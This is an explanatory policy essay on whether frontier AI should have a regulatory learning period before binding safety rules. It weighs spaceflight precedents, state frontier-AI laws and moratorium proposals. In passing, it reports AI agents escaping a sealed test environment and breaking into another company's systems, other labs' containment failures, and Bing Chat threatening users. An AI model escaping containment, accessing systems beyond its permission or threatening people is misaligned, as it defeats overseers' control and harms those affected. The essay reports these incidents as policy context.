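# Should frontier AI have a regulatory learning period before binding safety rules?

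## What a regulatory learning period is, and where AI law stands

A regulatory learning period is a fixed time during which a law bars or postpones certain safety rules so that people can gain experience with a technology before officials write them. The standard example is US commercial spaceflight. Since 2004 an act of Congress has kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, from issuing most rules to protect the people on board. Since 2024 several US policy writers have proposed a similar pause for artificial intelligence. The dispute is sharpest over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where the possible harms are largest and there is little experience to draw on. Supporters of a pause want lawmakers to find out which problems are real before they regulate. Opponents want binding safety rules now. Others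 would have developers report on their safety practices and accidents first, and leave the detailed rules for later.

The spaceflight law originally set an eight-year learning period. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In the meantime, passengers fly under informed consent, which means the operator must tell them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle.

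Financial regulators use a different device, the regulatory sandbox. A regulator lets selected firms test a product on real customers, under supervision, with some rules relaxed or clarified. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016. Firms outside the sandbox stay under the ordinary rules, whereas a learning period holds back rules for a whole industry.

### Moratorium, sunset date, preemption

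A moratorium is a legal ban on making or enforcing rules of a stated kind. A learning period is a moratorium that its sponsors justify by what can be learned while it lasts. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing any AI regulation for ten years. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) reports that supporters argued conflicting state laws would be a nightmare to comply with and would hold back American AI. That argument doesn't depend on anyone learning anything during the ten years.

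Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives two reasons for a time-limited ban on new AI rules in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). It would give small firms and open-source projects room to grow, and it would give policymakers and technical experts time to work out which problems need regulation at all. Only the second reason is about learning, so a proposal called a "learning period" may have other aims too.

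A sunset date is the date on which a law or provision ends unless the legislature renews it. For the spaceflight bar, that date is now January 1, 2028. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) argues in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that a policy must have a sunset date to count as an experiment, because laws "like zombies, are hard to kill". The model AI bill he drafted for Congress would expire after three years unless Congress extended or changed it.

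Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One bill can combine all these devices, as Frazier's does by using preemption to impose a moratorium on the states with a sunset date.

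### Three kinds of binding rule

Binding safety rules can take at least three forms, and people who argue about waiting do not always mean the same one, so "no binding rules yet" can describe several different situations.

A prescriptive rule specifies how a thing must be designed or operated. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, contained one. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, developers would have had to build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. This was a mild prescription because developers could decide how to engineer the shutdown capability, but they could not have substituted another safeguard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

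A performance-based rule sets a result to reach and leaves the method to the firm. SB 1047 also had one of these, which would have banned the commercial or public release of a model that posed a stated risk of severe harm, whatever the developer had done to prevent it. A person who opposed SB 1047 may therefore have objected to only one of its two kinds of rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a more recent example, the duty of care in a Senate draft. A duty of care obliges a firm to take reasonable precautions against harming others and lets the firm choose them. The weak point of any performance-based rule is the test for the result. An inspector can check whether a spacecraft cabin holds its pressure, but it is much harder to check whether a model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A supporter of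 waiting can fairly say that how to do this is one of the things still to be learned.

A transparency duty is a binding duty to publish or report information, such as safety plans or incidents, that sets no rules on design. California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, is the main example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for a developer's safety plan. That draft required developers to explain whether and how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks. A company could in principle meet such a duty with a weak plan, but it would have to publish that plan under its own name.

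Outside audits are a little harder to classify. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which mostly concerns the developer's own published plan and its reports. Audits make it harder to fake compliance with a transparency duty, but they set no requirements for how anyone builds a model.

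Proposals for a pause differ widely in reach. Thierer's original version, which Lichfield quotes, would have blocked new AI regulatory agencies, licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability" and confusing state laws. That list does not include a plain duty to report incidents, although Thierer complains elsewhere about "preemptive paperwork mandates" in state laws on AI discrimination. Frazier's bill would stop states from imposing requirements on AI development such as technical standards, licensing, limits on release, liability and compulsory safety testing. Its general clause covers "any law, regulation, or requirement" on development that reaches beyond the state's borders, which is probably broad enough to include a duty to publish a safety plan. Yet Frazier also praises SB 53 for requiring regular review of its own definitions. A reader has to check the clause to know whether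 a given "moratorium" would stop California from collecting incident reports.

None of these proposals would put AI developers outside the law. Thierer says explicitly that existing statutes would still apply to AI, including those on deceptive business practices, civil rights and product recalls, as would the remedies courts have developed for people who suffer harm. It is less clear how much this would protect against a catastrophe, since most of those remedies apply after the harm.

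### Barring the regulator, or barring the states

Congress has given the FAA authority over the safety of people on board spacecraft, but the spaceflight law bars the agency from using most of that authority until 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA may still restrict a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. This arrangement makes clear who is supposed to be learning and what happens when the restriction ends. The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it would then start work on performance-based rules.

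Most US proposals to defer AI rules instead stop the states from acting while no federal safety rule for frontier models exists. The House's ten-year ban was of this type, and so is Frazier's three-year bill. No federal agency has a suspended power over frontier models that it would regain when the ban ends. The states would get their powers back, but unless Congress had acted in the meantime, the law would be the same as before the ban.

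Thierer's proposal would bind federal, state and local rule-makers alike. The two precedents it cites are the spaceflight act, which restrained a federal agency, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from putting certain taxes on internet access and online commerce. The tax act is the closer precedent for the AI proposals because it restricted the states, though it dealt with taxes rather than safety. Congress made it permanent in 2016.

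A ban on state AI laws also affects what anyone can learn during the wait. Lichfield points out that there are few better ways to learn than having fifty states experiment at once, and that a ban would end those experiments. Lichfield and Frazier would both keep some of these experiments by letting states regulate how people use AI, in hiring or policing for instance, though both see a case for pausing state rules on how companies develop it. Frazier's reason is that a lab does not train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rule in effect applies to all of them. But most proposed frontier safety rules cover development, so this pause would stop state experiments with those rules.

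A federal law can displace state rules and put its own in their place on the same day, so preemption does not always mean waiting. The Obernolte–Trahan draft partly did this, and its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. That bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. According to the press release carried by Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws while imposing its duty of care. Neither bill would create a learning period, though people may have good reasons to dislike either one.

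### The law in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Law on frontier AI | Main kind of rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Transparency, plus a duty to reduce the gravest risks | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Transparency | In force |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Transparency | Starts January 1, 2027 |
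| Illinois | SB 315 | Transparency, with outside audits | Starts January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| US federal | No statute | None | Bills and drafts only |

The European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act's duties on providers of these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as duties to assess risks and disclose how the company manages them. That is roughly right, but the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce the systemic risks they find.

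Three US states have frontier AI laws, but only California's is in force today. A developer there must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review. New York's act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's approach is nearly the reverse of the spaceflight arrangement, because the regulator starts with reporting duties and may add to them as it learns.

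All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and all three place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Because the computing threshold is fixed, it may not keep pace with the frontier.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a consistent national standard, which bears on the case for preemption. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description fits frontier safety better. Davis Wright Tremaine find the definitions and core duties nearly the same in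 all three states; the laws differ in their audits, whistleblower protections and the agencies in charge. The patchwork complaint is stronger for AI law in general. Thierer counted more than 900 AI-related bills in the first three months of 2025, but Lichfield observes that most state AI laws regulate how people use AI, not the developers of large models.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, and it has not barred the states from acting. Both attempts to bar them in 2025 failed. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban from the budget bill, and in December lawmakers kept similar language out of the annual defense bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Federal arrangements for developers are voluntary, and they include an executive order on voluntary reviews of new models that Roll Call covered in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate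 draft will lapse with the outgoing Congress in early January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the change could bring a federal standard, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

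## The case for a learning period

Adam Thierer brought the learning period into AI policy with an essay on May 29, 2024, when more than 700 AI bills were pending in Congress and the states. He attached it to his testimony before Congress's Joint Economic Committee a week later. Thierer (2024) complained that lawmakers were acting on "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots" and asked Congress to pause most new AI rules while people learned more. Kevin Frazier, several Republicans in Congress, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to legal questions, have since made similar arguments.

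The case has five premises, though few supporters rely on all of them:

1. Regulators do not yet know which rules work.
2. Early rules fix today's designs in place.
3. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.
4. General law still covers harm from AI in the meantime.
5. Lawmakers can reverse a deferral.

Members of Congress usually also cite competition with China. Thierer quotes Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warning against rules like those of "Europe or California". Senator Ted Cruz said that putting government in charge of AI innovation would "almost ensure America loses the race to AI". This argument against heavy regulation would be just as strong after a learning period ended, so it does little to support a temporary pause in particular.

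### What Thierer proposed

Thierer's proposed ban on new AI rules has exceptions. States would keep some of their traditional authority, including over education, insurance and law enforcement. Governments could still enforce existing law, fill gaps in it, and use "transparency and education-based measures". That wording would probably allow a federal duty to publish safety plans.

Thierer also wanted Congress to require all 439 federal departments, by his count, to review how their existing rules apply to AI. Lawmakers could then pass narrow laws to fill the gaps. This review is the only organized learning in the proposal, and it would have taught Congress more about the law than about the technology. Thierer did not ask developers to report accidents or test results, and he did not say how long the pause should last.

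A year later, in April 2025, he told a House working group that a learning period moratorium should at a minimum stop states from regulating the "underlying power or capabilities" of frontier models, and he gave California's SB 1047 as the example. Ideally, he said, Congress would first displace state AI rules that obstruct interstate commerce, but he doubted it could agree on a federal framework, so he offered the moratorium as a fallback and "a way out of this predicament".

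### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

The House passed its own version on May 22, 2025, as one clause of a large budget bill. This type of budget bill can pass the Senate with 51 votes, while most other bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the clause's main sentence, which covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

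In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) acknowledged that the moratorium's definitions were broad. An automated decision system could be any process based on statistics or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. Credit scores, which lenders have used for decades, would seem to qualify.

The clause had four exemptions. A state could still have enforced:

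- laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy
- laws that simplified licensing, permits or zoning in ways that helped people adopt AI
- requirements on matters such as design, performance, data or liability, if federal law imposed them or if they applied equally to non-AI systems that do a comparable job
- reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like comparable systems

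Much of the argument was about the equal-treatment exemption, which would have let a state prosecute AI fraud under its ordinary fraud law, for example. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, argued that states could also save many AI-specific rules by rewording them. Lichfield quotes him suggesting that a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves could instead require all similar systems to disclose their key characteristics. But a state could hardly have reworded a frontier safety law such as SB 53 this way, because no non-AI product does a job comparable to a frontier model's.

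Frazier and Thierer also noted that the clause did not state its purpose, and it assigned nobody to learn anything during the ten years. Thierer still backed it, although it bound only the states. He told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Congress should impose a learning period to deal with "state overreach".

The Senate rejected the ban on July 1, with only one senator voting to keep it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association had supported it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), while 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it. A five-year compromise gained little support. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had backed the ban but decided it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservatives, and wanted federal laws on those subjects first.

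The objections that decided this vote were largely about matters such as AI voice cloning and children's safety online, so supporters can fairly say that it was not a judgment on a learning period for frontier models. A narrow pause on rules for model developers has never been put to a separate vote.

### Do regulators know too little?

"The best policy emerges from learned experience," wrote Dickinson and Frazier (2025) in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that experience is especially important for AI because AI is a large collection of different computing methods, and a legislator who tries to regulate it as one product will write a rule that is too broad or too narrow.

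Supporters' favorite example is Colorado. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes Chilson on the state's 2024 AI law. Legislators had to specify that the law did not cover calculators and spellcheckers unless they became "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision". The state was soon debating a major overhaul, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the law, supported the federal moratorium. The article also notes that the European Union was considering delaying parts of its AI Act. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

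These are good examples of lawmakers regulating before they knew how, but they mostly concern AI that helps make decisions about people, in areas like hiring. The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. For frontier models, the better evidence is that there is no settled test for whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Even so, a lack of knowledge is a reason to wait only if waiting supplies the knowledge. Developers and users will discover what models can do whether or not there are rules, but somebody has to try rules to learn which ones work. Lichfield raised this objection to stopping the states' experiments. Frazier and Thierer reply that states could still pass laws that treat AI like any other technology, and that a few unusual state laws would quickly add up to a heavy burden, especially for small companies. Their reply addresses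 the burden of state laws, but it does not explain how Congress would find out whether, say, outside audits catch anything if no state may require them.

### Would early rules freeze the technology?

A legislature writes a rule around the designs that exist at the time. An engineer who later finds a better design has to get the rule changed or argue that the new design complies. Both take time and money, so companies may keep building the old design because they know it is legal.

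Commercial spaceflight companies have long used this argument against FAA rules. Virgin Galactic flew passengers in a winged craft released from a larger aircraft, while Blue Origin launched a capsule on a rocket and brought it down under parachutes. A detailed rule on how passengers must escape from a failing capsule would make little sense for the winged craft. Congress partly accepted the argument in the 2004 spaceflight act, which includes a finding that safety standards should evolve with the industry, without stifling new technology or exposing people on board to needless risk.

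The International Center for Law & Economics cites the growth of SpaceX and Blue Origin since then as evidence that restraint works. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SpaceX grew mainly by launching satellites and cargo, which the 2004 bar on safety rules for people on board did not affect. When SpaceX began carrying NASA's astronauts, NASA set its own safety requirements for the capsule.

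Applied to AI, the argument works best against prescriptive rules. The computing threshold in the three state frontier laws is a small example of the problem, since a developer who gets the same abilities from less computation would escape the law. The argument has less force against performance-based rules, and Thierer himself tells policymakers to regulate the outputs of AI systems rather than their inputs. It has hardly any force against transparency duties, because a company can change its design and publish a new plan.

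Yet Frazier and Thierer did object to transparency laws. In 2025 they singled out bills in New York and Illinois because of the expense to developers of "bespoke reporting requirements" and regular outside audits. The case against this kind of rule therefore depends on who pays for compliance.

### Who pays for compliance?

Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A company needs lawyers to read it and staff to keep records whether it has ten customers or ten million, so the cost takes a larger share of a small firm's income. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, Thierer quoted the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". If each state has its own law, a company repeats some of that work for each one, and a firm that wants one product for the whole country has to meet the strictest version of every rule. Obernolte called fifty sets of state rules "an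 enormous barrier to entry for innovation".

By 2025, 19 states had passed their own privacy laws. The AEI article quotes a senior policy executive at a large technology company who said the firm would be legally "defensible" but might never be "technically compliant". If a company that large cannot fully comply, a startup has little chance of doing so.

The International Center for Law & Economics also cites two estimates, neither of them about AI. One projects that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law will cost the US economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The other found that regulation acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and cut innovation by 5.4%. Those percentages match estimates by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen for French labor rules that begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Because those rules exempt the smallest firms, the study is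 poor evidence that small firms suffer most, but it does support the broader point that regulation can reduce innovation.

The small-firm argument is weaker for frontier safety rules because the state laws have a $500 million revenue threshold. Thierer asked Congress to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different legal definitions, but an entrepreneur in that position would not be training a frontier model.

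Supporters can answer that small firms build their products on large models and will be harmed indirectly if those models become more expensive or arrive later. They also worry about open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to use and adapt. The indirect harm is real but probably small when a law only requires a company with billions in revenue to publish a plan and report accidents, and it would be much larger under a licensing system. The premise is convincing for the many state laws on how people use AI but weak for the frontier laws that states have passed.

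### General law in the meantime

Existing statutes and court remedies would still apply to AI during a moratorium. Frazier and Thierer quote Lina Khan, a critic of the technology industry who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the effects of these laws are easier to predict than those of a new statute because courts have refined them over decades.

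Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent against very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it can pay and a plaintiff has to show who caused the damage. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, the damage would probably exceed what the company could pay, and its cause would probably be hard to prove. The center does not really dispute this. It says that problems on the scale of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, are matters for Congress and not for a patchwork of states. That is a sound argument about which government should act, but it doesn't settle when Congress should act, and a supporter of immediate federal safety rules could agree with it.

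Thierer's proposal also limits the remedy he relies on. Ordinary negligence claims would go ahead, but legislators could not strengthen liability during the pause if those claims turned out to be too weak.

### Can lawmakers undo a deferral?

Supporters think a mistaken pause would be easier to correct than a bad regulation. A pause has an end date, and the House's version would not have stopped Congress or federal agencies from acting sooner. Thierer pointed out that Congress could still legislate on AI when it saw a clear harm. In April 2025 the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, against intimate deepfakes, by 409 votes to 2. A bad regulation, by contrast, tends to gain an agency and a compliance industry that will defend it.

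According to the AEI article, the strongest objection to a moratorium is that it "takes options off the table". It replies that a legislature's freedom to regulate hurts investors, who cannot plan around laws that may change every year. Preventing states from regulating for a fixed time would give companies some certainty and put pressure on Congress, whose members could no longer use state activity as an excuse for doing nothing. The author would have been happy with five years instead of ten.

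This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that a pause is easy to reverse. A moratorium that Congress can lift at any time gives investors little certainty, while one that is hard to lift gives them certainty but takes the safeguard away from the public. The prediction about pressure is also doubtful, because companies that benefit from having no rules would have less reason to ask Congress for any. Finally, ending a deferral doesn't undo harm that happened during it, which matters far more for the worst harms that frontier rules are meant to prevent than for a misleading chatbot.

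### What the precedents can support

The spaceflight act gives supporters an example of Congress deliberately holding back safety rules so that an industry could mature. The Internet Tax Freedom Act shows that Congress can stop states and cities from burdening a new national market, and the internet economy did very well afterwards. Thierer wants a ban because he thinks moratoria have worked better than instructing regulators to hold back. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 directed the Federal Communications Commission to refrain from regulating in certain cases, and he says the commission mostly ignored it.

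The spaceflight comparison is much weaker for proposals that restrain only the states. During the spaceflight learning period, the FAA has continued to license launches to protect people on the ground, so the agency that may one day write the rules has seen the vehicles and the accidents. Under a ban on state AI laws, Congress would be supposed to learn, but it has no agency that licenses frontier models or must receive reports on them. Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that in the 1990s Congress put no new tax or regulatory system in place of the state laws it displaced, and "left the field mostly free to develop".

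That worked tolerably for taxes, where a state that waits loses some revenue, but it lacks the main thing needed for learning about safety. A proposal closer to the spaceflight act would give a federal agency authority over frontier models, suspend most of its power to write rules until a set date, and require developers to report to it in the meantime. Supporters of a learning period could adopt this without giving up any of their premises, although Thierer is unlikely to, given his aversion to new AI agencies.

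### The argument after the incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 made it harder to call the dangers hypothetical. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures of their own at about the same time, according to LawAI (2026), an account from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that held an event on the incidents in August.

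Some Republicans became more open to regulation. In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). President Trump saw no role for Congress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers in general more willing to regulate AI development, but expected no quick result.

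Thierer's main complaint changed. In 2024 he feared a flood of formal rules. In June 2026, after the takedown of an Anthropic model, he and Chilson warned about an "escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). By August he was describing "the worst of all worlds", with officials governing AI case by case while Congress did nothing, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026). This criticism is fair, but it also supports the case for binding rules. Officials without a statute to follow will improvise when something goes wrong, and a learning period without emergency powers would leave them in that position.

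The proposals he was answering had also become more drastic. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development indefinitely and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), contrasting the bill with a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. The expected cost of a mistaken rule has grown with the industry, which is probably the best new argument for a learning period.

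Others on the same side now ask for a light federal law more than for a delay. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). After the midterm elections he saw an opportunity for rules that address "core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation", since the new Congress will have to get any bill past the president's veto (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). But these writers don't support preemption of state laws unconditionally. When press reports in June suggested that the White House might exchange preemption for a package of online safety bills, Thierer and a colleague rejected the deal in R Street Institute's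 *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026).

Thierer doubts that the new Congress will pass any comprehensive law. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he predicts that Democrats will prefer investigations and subpoenas, and that states will keep adding AI laws, mainly on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing.

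## The case for binding safety rules now

Opponents of a learning period mostly accept that nobody yet knows which rules work best for frontier AI, but see this as a reason to start regulating. Some of the harms they fear are irreversible, and many would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The companies that would gain from a delay also hold most of the evidence. Laws take years to pass while models change in months, and a temporary ban on rules tends to attract lobbying to keep it.

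The coalition that fought the ten-year ban in 2025 was broad, and few of its members worked on frontier models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) published the open letter that about 140 organizations, including teachers' and nurses' unions, civil rights groups and Mozilla, sent to Congress on May 19. Most of the harms they listed come from the way people and companies use AI, such as sexualized chatbot conversations with children, biased health-care decisions and deepfake pornography. They mentioned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons only briefly. Two weeks later 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, objected to the same clause, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. They were defending their own power to legislate, so their objection doesn't show that they wanted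 rules on frontier models.

The case for frontier rules comes mainly from AI safety researchers and associated groups. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments, the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders with 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

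### Some harms are irreversible

If Congress passes a safety rule that turns out to be useless, companies waste money on it until Congress repeals it. But if Congress waits and someone uses a model to start an epidemic in the meantime, even an excellent law passed afterward can't bring back the people who died. Opponents of waiting would therefore accept a fair number of useless rules to avoid even a small chance of a disaster like that.

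The argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the chance is more than negligible and the rule would reduce it. How large the chance must be depends on the size of the loss, the cost of the rule and how much people would learn by waiting.

A more everyday version of the problem already arises when some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. Anyone can then copy the model and modify it on their own computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the research by a large international group of experts, that this makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. A safety rule adopted a year after the weights are published would do nothing about the copies people had already made.

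The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), write of catastrophic risk that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" and think governments should not act on speculative estimates. This is a fair objection to putting a precise number on the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That is far from finding that the models would help, but the companies were testing their own products, so the worry is hard to dismiss as science fiction.

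A better reply is that rules can do permanent harm too. If a rule delays a useful medicine by a year, repealing it won't help the patients who died waiting for it. This is a strong objection to sweeping measures such as an indefinite pause on AI development, which would hold back nearly everything the technology could do. It is much weaker against a duty to assess a model's risks before release, because the largest developers have already publicly committed to doing so.

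### The people at risk never agreed to it

Unlike a passenger on a commercial spacecraft, who has read a warning, a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted cyberattack has had no warning and may never have used the model. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, since a developer that doesn't pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that holds a model back for extra testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. If the law required both companies to test, the careful one would lose fewer customers by doing so.

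Supporters of a learning period answer that injured people can sue under existing law. The signatories of the 2025 letter made a good point in response. With state AI laws blocked, they wrote, regulators would in many cases find it "virtually impossible" to see far enough into an AI system to enforce even ordinary law, such as the law against discrimination. But they weakened their case by calling the ban on state AI laws "total immunity", because it exempted laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

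### The evidence dilemma

Both sides say that policy should rest on evidence, but AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Their report makes no policy recommendations, and its writers include people who disagree about what to do, among them Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani.

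In 2024 several prominent people called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while asking for risk management "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should have a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in reply.

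Supporters of binding rules object mainly that developers control much of the evidence. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they choose how much of this to publish. They also have in-house models that are more capable than any outsiders can study. Outside scientists cannot repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So if a legislature promises to regulate once it sees convincing evidence of danger, the companies it would regulate largely decide whether it sees any. This gives companies a reason not to look hard for dangers or publish what they find, since doing so brings regulation closer.

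Ordinary legal caution makes this worse. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. Ford's internal documents counted against it in a 1981 judgment over a car's design. A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, and that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Their example from AI is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Nobody was hurt, but Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on the cause, so people outside the company learned little from it.

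They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This comparison is less useful than the argument about who holds the evidence, because it explains why an industry might ask for more proof but not whether AI is dangerous. Tobacco companies also denied that their products were harmful, whereas many people at AI companies talk openly about the harm AI could do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

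Developers have disclosed a good deal without a general legal duty. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several disclosed containment failures in the summer of 2026. The groups behind the September letter gave the companies some credit but complained that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also accused companies of not being fully open about incidents with unreleased models, which outsiders can do little to check.

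The argument about evidence supports some rules much better than others. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They want 15 measures soon, nearly all of them meant to produce information. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government, report on internal and independent risk assessments, document their security measures and shutdown procedures, and report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. The case for licensing, or for a power to block models, therefore has to rest mainly on the argument from irreversible harm.

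Some critics worry that reporting duties would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Their reply is convincing as long as the officials who read the reports are competent and have no reason to exaggerate the danger.

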